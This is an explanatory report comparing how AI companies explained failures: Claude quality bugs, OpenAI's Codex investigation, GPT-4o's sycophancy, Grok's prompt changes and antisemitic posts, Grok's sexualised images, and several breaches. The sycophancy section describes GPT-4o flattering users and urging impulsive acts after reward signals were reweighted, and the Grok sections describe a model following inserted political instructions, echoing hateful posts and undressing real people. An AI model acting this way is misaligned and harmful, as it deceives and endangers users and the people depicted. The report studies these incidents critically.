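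About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many people when each person makes a lot of requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who made 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. In practice the chances weren't independent, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

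On 25 August, engineers misconfigured servers that use Google's chips. Code meant to make the servers faster then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense. An answer to a question in English could have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

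The remaining bug affected how Claude's servers choose tokens. To avoid nonsense, they choose only from the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 99%. The model calculates probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for Google's chips, converted some of the calculations to a more precise 32-bit format. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4003 and 0.4001. In the 16-bit format, both round to about 0.4004 and tie, while in the 32-bit format the first remains higher. Steps that should have identified the same token as the most likely could therefore produce different results, and sometimes the most likely token disappeared from the list of candidates.

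Anthropic had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers released new code without the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug that affected the fast, approximate method the servers used to find the most likely tokens. For certain models and batch sizes, this method returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. They confirmed it in the Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on 4 September. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too. The servers now use an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

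### Why Anthropic was slow to confirm the problem

Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks and tries changes on a small scale first, but it admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, which makes a fault harder to see in the scores. If a healthy model solves 70% of the 500 programming tasks in a test, a fault that spoiled 0.8% of the answers would lower the score by about half a percentage point. Chance alone often moves a score like this by two points.

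Privacy rules also slowed the search. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't see the answers people were complaining about. Anthropic promised tools for investigating complaints without reducing privacy, and more sensitive tests that would run continuously on its live systems, but set no deadlines.

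Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't confirm a problem until 29 August. In a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), it said Opus 4.1 had given some users worse answers for two and a half days from 25 August, which couldn't explain complaints from three weeks earlier. Anthropic didn't confirm the Sonnet 4 routing bug until 9 September, five weeks after it began, when it said in *Model output quality* (2025) that the bug had been resolved as of 4 September. According to the postmortem, engineers started releasing the fix on 4 September but took until as late as 16 September to finish installing it on Anthropic's own platform.

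Anthropic had some reason to be cautious about the early complaints. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, points out that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions one possible explanation, that people get used to a tool that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

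In March 2026 users began complaining about Claude Code again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the problems to three changes in the software around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic engineers lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

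The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a conversation after an hour's break, engineers meant the program to delete the old reasoning once, but it kept doing so on every later turn. As the model lost more of the record of what it had been trying to do, it seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug also prevented the program from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

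On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The line told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 in its final answer. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of testing, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one score, and engineers removed the line on 20 April. The fault was in the prompt, which can change a model's behaviour even when the infrastructure works.

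Code reviews and automated tests had missed the deletion bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

Anthropic had disclosed the lower effort setting at the time, in a message inside the program. Axios reported on 16 April that when it asked about the complaints, the company pointed to a 6 March post about that setting. Engineers had fixed the deletion bug six days before the article appeared. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the roughly seven-week wait between the first change and the explanation, and argues that developers need information during an incident.

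The April account may also be incomplete. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, which found that Claude had started reading less code before editing it. In her data, the shift began in late February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data because the program had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning. He also told users that since early February the model had been deciding for itself how much to reason, a change that Anthropic doesn't discuss in its April account.

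### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI had received similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. Its staff saw no sign of a problem in their own use or in their main statistics, but in late October they announced an investigation. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) presented the Codex team's results a week later.

The team first improved the command for sending feedback so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. All OpenAI employees switched to the same setup as customers. A group of engineers then spent a week thinking of possible causes and testing each one. They ran tests on every type of hardware and used statistics to look for conditions under which customers were more likely to stop using Codex.

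OpenAI's team found no single large fault in Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and repeated summaries made the model less accurate. A bug in token selection sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean, but it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also listed possible causes it had ruled out, such as recent changes to Codex's prompts.

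A negative result like this is hard for outsiders to check, and the investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces a problem to a security change OpenAI released on 1 October. Programs that Codex started no longer received the same settings from the user's computer and fell back to other behaviour without any obvious error message. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. OpenAI had tested every version of Codex's command-line program from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one, but Fitch says the fault appeared only on computers set up in certain ways. That probably explains why the tests missed it, and it means the fault can't account for most of the complaints.

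| Question | Anthropic, September 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Dates for each bug and fix | Date of the complaints, but not of most faults | Dates for each change and its reversal |
| Technical cause? | Three bugs, one explained with code | Several small faults, no main cause | Three product changes, one with a bug |
| How did anyone detect it? | Users complained | Users complained | Users complained |
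| The organisation's mistakes? | Noisy tests, and a missed link to the routing change | Flaws in the product, little about why tests missed them | Wrong default setting, and too few tests of the prompt |
| Who was affected? | Detailed shares for the routing bug only | A share of sessions for one bug | Models and products, no share of users |
| What will change? | Better tests, without deadlines | A permanent team, and some repairs within days | Wider tests and gradual releases, without deadlines |

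### What Microsoft's internal records show

In all three cases, users noticed the problem before the company confirmed it. Researchers at Microsoft have measured how often this happens there.

Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's AI services from 2020 to early 2024. People, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automatic monitoring found the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to bring under control than those in the other cloud services.

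Only 14.5% of the serious incidents that the researchers examined closely involved invalid output, including faulty content filters. Another 49.8% involved slow or failing services, and 35.7% involved failures to set up models or computing resources. The most common causes were infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%) and code bugs (21.5%).

Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. They attributed about 60% to the inference engine, where most failures were request timeouts or exhausted server resources. Only about five incidents involved invalid output caused by a wrong configuration. Automatic monitoring detected 74% of the incidents, but this doesn't show that detection had improved since the earlier study, because the two studies covered different services and selected incidents differently.

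Both studies probably undercount quality problems, since an incident enters the records only after a person or a monitor detects it. Outsiders can't check this because Chen and colleagues withheld the actual number of incidents under company policy, and Ranganathan and colleagues couldn't share their raw data under confidentiality agreements.

### Why these failures get postmortems

Anthropic and OpenAI had few of the reasons companies usually have to stay silent after a security breach. Nobody had attacked them, and an explanation of how a server rounds numbers is of little use to an attacker. Paying customers, many of them programmers, had already noticed the problem, as they do in most outages. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions in spring 2026 and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

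Because large models are expensive to run, many users suspected Anthropic of secretly making Claude worse to save money. In September 2025 the company wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". It also gave dates and symptoms that users could compare with what they had seen, since a denial alone would have convinced few of them. Willison, in *Anthropic*, welcomed the detail but thought the company's reputation for reliability had suffered.

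But finding a bug doesn't prove that a company never lowers quality on purpose. Two of the September bugs came from code meant to make the servers faster, and in March 2026 Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse results in exchange for speed. It told users about that choice, but its statement in April that it never intentionally degrades its models is true only of the models themselves, not of the default settings. Two months later, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had retreated from hidden limits on a newer model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers now have more reason to ask for evidence when Anthropic blames a bug.

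Most problems with AI services are never explained in this much detail. Wu's archive suggests that about 95% of vendors' status reports give no cause. The three long accounts followed weeks of public complaints from programmers, who can often tell when code is wrong. People who use a model for advice or translation may find it harder to recognise a bad answer, so a fault that affected only them could last longer and end without a postmortem.

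## Unwanted model behaviour at OpenAI and xAI

In April 2025 ChatGPT began flattering its users, and in July Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X. In both cases the servers worked normally, and the models produced what their training and instructions had made likely. The faults that degraded Claude, by contrast, came from misdirected requests and chips that miscalculated. OpenAI mainly attributed its problem to training, while xAI mostly blamed instructions that it said shouldn't have been there.

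### How training made GPT-4o too agreeable

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

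OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributed the behaviour to too much attention to "short-term feedback" but did not describe how the company had tested the update. Willison (2025) called this first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good outage postmortem.

The second post explains how OpenAI adjusts a model's behaviour. The model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The trained model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

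Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while a signal based on users' reactions gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

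In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights or any test scores, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

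### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of questions and has experienced staff try the model by hand. It then gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old version.

The automated tests mostly gave good results, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't made their work part of the release process. Users in the trial seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence, because the trial counted thumbs-up reactions, which had also helped to train the model. If people tend to reward flattery, the same bias would affect both the training and the trial. OpenAI admits that the trial lacked the right measurements but doesn't mention this overlap.

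Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI gives a good answer to the fourth of the six questions, about the organisation's own mistakes. It described the disagreement before the launch and presented the decision as the company's, without naming a tester or manager. Its answer on who was affected is weaker. OpenAI mentions ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in the first post, but doesn't estimate in either post how many received the update or say whether it harmed anyone. It also gives no examples of the bad answers, so readers who hadn't used the update would have to look elsewhere to find out how bad they were.

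### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the measurements looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, take hand testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It admitted that it hadn't announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations, but set no deadline for this or its other promises.

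Some of OpenAI's promises are easy to check. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from a sycophancy test and let users choose from several preset personalities, an option it had promised in the first post. The complaints about Codex that autumn partly tested OpenAI's willingness to doubt its own numbers, and the company eventually investigated the complaints at length.

The most important promise is the hardest to verify because outsiders seldom learn what testers thought of a model before its launch. That summer, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare what OpenAI had said with what it had done, after a newspaper article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

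### Grok's instructions in February and May 2025

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed it. He said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Babuschkin, Musk had no part in it and xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

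Babuschkin didn't name the employee, but colleagues could probably have worked out who it was, and in his remark about culture he blamed that person's attitude. He was more useful on how the mistake happened. According to eWeek, he said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the instruction would help, and that code reviewers had missed it. If reviewers had the chance to see the change, the fault wasn't only the employee's. Babuschkin also said that the system was "working as it should" because the prompt was open to users. The openness did work, but the reviewers had still let the instruction through.

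Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives another example, in which the question was about a picture of a dog.

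The next day xAI published a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change had bypassed its review process and violated its "internal policies and core values". The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night.

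### What "unauthorised change" leaves out

Suppose Harbourline had attributed its March outage to an unauthorised configuration change. Even if this were true, customers would learn only what triggered the outage. They wouldn't learn that the test database had no connection limit, so the next authorised change could cause the same failure.

xAI didn't disclose who could change the prompt. Its promise to stop employees from doing so without review implies that at least one employee could, but the number is unknown. xAI also didn't explain how the change avoided review. A colleague might have approved it without reading it, an administrator might have used an emergency permission, or someone might have edited the live system directly. Each would need a different fix. VentureBeat concluded that the change could have been a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or a failed experiment,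 and xAI didn't give enough information to tell which.

Reviewers had also missed the February change, so the same safeguard had failed twice in three months. In its May statement, xAI didn't mention the earlier failure or any repairs that followed it.

The explanation also leaves open why Grok followed the instruction so readily and why nobody stopped it sooner. Developers train models to follow system prompts, so some obedience is unsurprising. But a simple automatic check might have detected that Grok was raising the same political topic in answers to questions about baseball and dogs. xAI said the new monitoring team would handle answers its automated systems missed, which suggests that it already had such systems and they missed these answers.

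In breach notices, "unauthorised" usually describes an intruder. The word makes xAI sound like a victim, although the change apparently came from inside the company. A company may have good reasons not to identify an employee, including privacy and possible disciplinary action. But xAI could have explained what access the person had and which step of the review had failed, even if the person acted deliberately and so fell outside the protection that just culture gives to honest mistakes.

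Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok had often expressed opinions contrary to Musk's, including on immigration. This is some evidence that xAI's leaders didn't control everything Grok produced. It makes a single improper change more plausible, but doesn't show who was responsible.

### The July explanation

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised late on 11 July and gave its most detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

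At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that prepared requests before they reached the model. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI's engineers then ran "ablations", removing parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and traced the behaviour to three instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and echo hateful posts in the same thread.

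The July statement is much better than the May one. It gives the times, quotes the instructions and explains how they could have combined to cause the harm. xAI deleted the instructions and said it had rebuilt the system around them, but it didn't explain why old instructions were still in the code or why its tests had missed them. The May repairs were meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and the July instructions apparently got in through other code. xAI also wrote that it had noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed active until about three that afternoon, 16 hours after it began. Grok kept replying for at least about three hours after staff first saw the problem, and xAI didn't explain the delay.

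xAI's account omits another possible cause. Czopek reports that over the preceding weekend the company had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says xAI removed the directive on the day of the posts. Willison had first guessed that this line was to blame. xAI's ablations may have ruled it out, but the company didn't publish their results.

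People outside xAI also disagreed about how much a prompt could explain. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt, arguing that a small change couldn't push other companies' models into praising Nazis. Both could be right, since a prompt can affect any model but training limits how much. Bicking offered no tests of other models, and xAI didn't discuss Grok's training in its explanation, so readers can't tell whether the prompt or the training mattered more. OpenAI had explained its own training in some detail two months earlier.

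### Whether the published prompts stayed current

Publishing system prompts was an improvement, and many companies don't publish theirs. It allowed journalists to report the "politically incorrect" line on 7 July, the day before Grok's antisemitic posts. It also let outsiders examine a fix a week later. Grok 4, a new model, has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. On 15 July xAI announced that it had changed the prompts to stop both behaviours, and Willison found the new instructions on GitHub.

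But the three instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts had never appeared in any version of the prompts it published on GitHub. Willison pointed out that xAI was updating the collection by hand and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

xAI later updated the collection rarely or not at all. In late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, showed that xAI had last changed it six months earlier. xAI might have stopped publishing changes, or the prompts might not have changed, though that seems unlikely for a product under constant development. The collection contains no sign of the restrictions on images that X announced in January 2026, but those could have been filters separate from the prompts.

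Even a complete collection of Grok's prompts would show only part of how xAI controls it. The Decoder reports that in April 2025 tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. Further training or some other control could have caused the change in Grok's answers. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

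### Sexualised images in early 2026

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and X users began asking the chatbot to undress real people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images showed child sexual abuse. X, which xAI had bought in 2025, didn't restrict the feature until 8 January 2026.

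In early January X's safety account warned that X would treat people who used Grok to make illegal content like people who uploaded it, according to a BBC report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. GB News' *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom* quotes the nearest thing to an admission, a Grok reply about having "identified lapses in safeguards". The reply isn't a company statement, because a chatbot generates plausible text and has no access to its developer's findings unless someone provides them. In May 2025 Grok had similarly generated a reply blaming a "rogue employee", a detail that wasn't in xAI's statement.

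In a post quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes produce something unexpected, and said the company would then fix the bug immediately. Like "unauthorised change", this attributes the problem to someone else's improper act. It also fits the facts poorly, because Vergnolle describes users who needed only a photograph and a few words. Grok was doing what they asked, so the question is why xAI had released an image editor that would do it.

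Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk's X over Grok sexual deepfake images* reports that X announced on 14 January that it would stop users from creating images that put people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. Taylor Wessing cites reports that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear the next morning.

| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | xAI, February 2025 | xAI, May 2025 | xAI, July 2025 | X and xAI, January 2026 |
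|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Dates of release and reversal | The instruction, without times | Time of the change only | Times of the update and its removal | Little beyond the new restrictions |
| Technical cause? | Training changes that weakened the main reward signal | A line in the prompt | A change to the prompt, wording withheld | Old instructions restored by new code | "Adversarial hacking", unexplained |
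| How did anyone detect it? | Monitoring and user feedback | Users read the prompt | Not stated | Staff saw bad replies | Not stated |
| The organisation's mistakes? | No sycophancy test, and testers overruled | Reviewers missed the change | Someone got around the review | Outdated code, with no reason given | None clearly admitted |
| Who was affected? | No number | No number | No number | Grok's replies on X, no number | No number |
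| What will change? | New tests and launch rules, without deadlines | Instruction removed | Published prompts, stricter review, monitoring | Instructions deleted, more testing | Limits on images in some countries |

xAI had explained the July posts far better than the images, although the images harmed identifiable people and researchers had counted them. The legal risk was probably part of the reason. Sharing intimate images of people without their consent is a crime in Britain, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A full account of missing safeguards could have helped regulators and victims to build a case, as it could after a breach. X's warning to users also suggests that it saw the images as their misconduct more than as a failure of its own.

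Regulators received more information than the public. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January, and both X and xAI replied by 9 January. Ofcom asked xAI to urgently clarify how it was protecting British users, and opened an investigation into X on 12 January. When someone later requested a copy of X's reply, Ofcom confirmed that it existed but refused to release it.

The promised restrictions may not have solved the problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. The European Commission opened its own case in January, and in December Vergnolle still described it as a test of whether the EU can enforce its rules. The Commission is asking whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to its service, according to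 Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images*. A good postmortem would have covered this, including who tested the image editor and what they found.

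## Breaches of AI developers' own systems

In early 2023, a bug at OpenAI showed some customers' details to other customers, and the company published a technical explanation within four days. In the same period, an intruder stole details of OpenAI's research from an internal forum. Executives told staff about the intruder in April, but the public did not learn of the theft until *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

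### The caching bug

OpenAI shut down ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 after reports that some users could see the titles of other people's chats, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT's March 20 Outage*. To save time, ChatGPT's servers kept copies of users' information in Redis, a fast data store. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, the open-source library that connected its servers to Redis.

The library reused a pool of connections. On each connection, a server sent a request and then collected the answer. If something cancelled the request before the server collected the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. Suppose Ana opens her account page and closes it at once, leaving her details in the connection. If Ben's request for his account page then uses that connection, he may see Ana's details. Most mix-ups caused an error because the server expected a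 different kind of data, but when the kinds matched, the wrong answer looked valid.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI had made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. It later found that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active over the next nine hours. These included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. Other users could have seen them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting their own subscription page during those hours, so OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else.

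OpenAI announced these findings on 24 March, according to a post reproduced in ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers' payment information*. The company explained the cause as thoroughly as a good outage postmortem does, and had already added checks that cached data belonged to the user requesting it. But it didn't describe the server change or explain why nobody had foreseen its effect. It also didn't give the number of subscribers, so readers couldn't work out how many people the 1.2% represented.

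The incident was an outage as well as a data leak, because OpenAI had taken ChatGPT offline. Customers knew something had gone wrong and were waiting for an explanation.

### The intruder in the staff forum

Customers had no such reason to ask about the hacker. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the Times report, says the hacker took details from employees' discussions of OpenAI's latest technologies but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models.

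Executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. As far as they knew, the hacker was a private person who wasn't working for another country, so they saw no threat to national security and didn't report the theft to the FBI or other police.

These reasons come from two people who spoke anonymously to the Times, not from a public statement by OpenAI. The first is consistent with breach laws, which mostly protect personal information. The second depends on whether the executives were right about the hacker, which the police had no chance to check.

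After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed work at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The Times describes the memo as being about weak security rather than the decision to stay silent. According to GZERO Media, other employees worried that if a private individual could get in, a foreign government could too. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 for leaking other information, and he considered the dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the concerns he raised hadn't led to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims.

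The executives' view of the risk was easier to defend then than it would be now. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest technology probably wouldn't do great harm to society. Less than two years later, Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of vetted organisations because of its hacking abilities.

### Accidental exposures

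In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found within minutes a database at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. Wiz alerted DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz published its own account on 29 January, according to Fortune (2025).

Wiz's post describes what was exposed and how its researchers found it, but quotes nothing from DeepSeek. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, which doesn't establish when the database became public. Wiz doesn't say how many users' chats were in it or whether anyone else had copied them. DeepSeek was better placed to answer those questions because Wiz had deliberately limited its searches.

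Anthropic exposed its own code rather than customers' data. On 31 March 2026, security researcher Chaofan Shou found the full source code of Claude Code on npm, the public library where Anthropic distributes the program. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that the latest version included a source map, a debugging file that links a finished program to the code its programmers wrote. Shou posted his discovery on X, and within hours people had copied the code to several other sites.

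Anthropic called the leak of its AI coding tool's source code "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, gave more detail on X, writing that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and that a manual step in the release "should have been better automated" (ITPro, *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*). His explanation is blameless in the engineers' sense and gives the company something to fix, although he didn't say what the step was.

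Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, suggested to Nolan that somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this, but if staff did follow the safeguards, the safeguards failed to catch the file. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, so any fixes made then weren't enough. Days before the March leak, Anthropic had also left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos.

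### Breaches at suppliers

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) is close to an ordinary breach notice. It reports that Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers, discovered an intruder on 9 November and sent OpenAI the stolen data on 25 November. OpenAI published the notice the next day. The stolen data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or payment details.

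OpenAI wrote that "this was not a breach of OpenAI's systems" and didn't say how the intruder had got into Mixpanel's. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that, according to Mixpanel, the attack began with a fraudulent text message. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and promised stricter security requirements for suppliers. It didn't explain why it had chosen to give an analytics company customers' names and email addresses. In December it corrected the notice to add that the breach had affected some ChatGPT users as well as developers, though it said it had notified all of them in the original round.

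OpenAI disclosed more after another supplier's failure in spring 2026. On 31 March, attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a programming library. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran it. That process had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published ten days later, that the attackers probably hadn't stolen the certificate, but it replaced the certificate anyway and asked Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

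This notice has a paragraph on the root cause, which OpenAI called a misconfiguration of its own. The process used a "floating tag", a label that can later point to different code, instead of naming one exact version. It also had no minimum waiting period for newly published packages. Engineers at other companies could check their own settings for both mistakes.

The two notices differ in much the same way as the security reports from Google and CircleCI. Mac users had to act, and the company had to persuade them that the request was genuine. People whose email addresses had leaked from Mixpanel could only watch for deceptive messages.

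### People who got into restricted models and internal systems

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private Discord channel had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web, they had apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier ones. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the guess drew on information hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

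Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. It hadn't confirmed how many people had used the model or for how long (The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic's Mythos AI System*). Bloomberg reported that the unauthorized users still had access, which suggests that Anthropic hadn't noticed.

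Outsiders also supplied most of the detail about an intrusion at OpenAI. On 25 July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron uploaded a malicious image to OpenAI's public help forum. This gave them control of the forum's server, where they found login tokens that worked on other OpenAI services. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the researchers used an employee's account to reach the company's private code and submitted a harmless change as proof. They said they stopped there and did not study or download the code.

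Hacktron published its account on 18 September, eight weeks later. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the flaw about 14 hours after hearing of it. A spokesperson said the company had "narrowed the permissions" on the forum's login tokens and cancelled the affected ones, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. As with Mollema's account of the Entra ID flaw, engineers could learn far more from Hacktron's account than from OpenAI.

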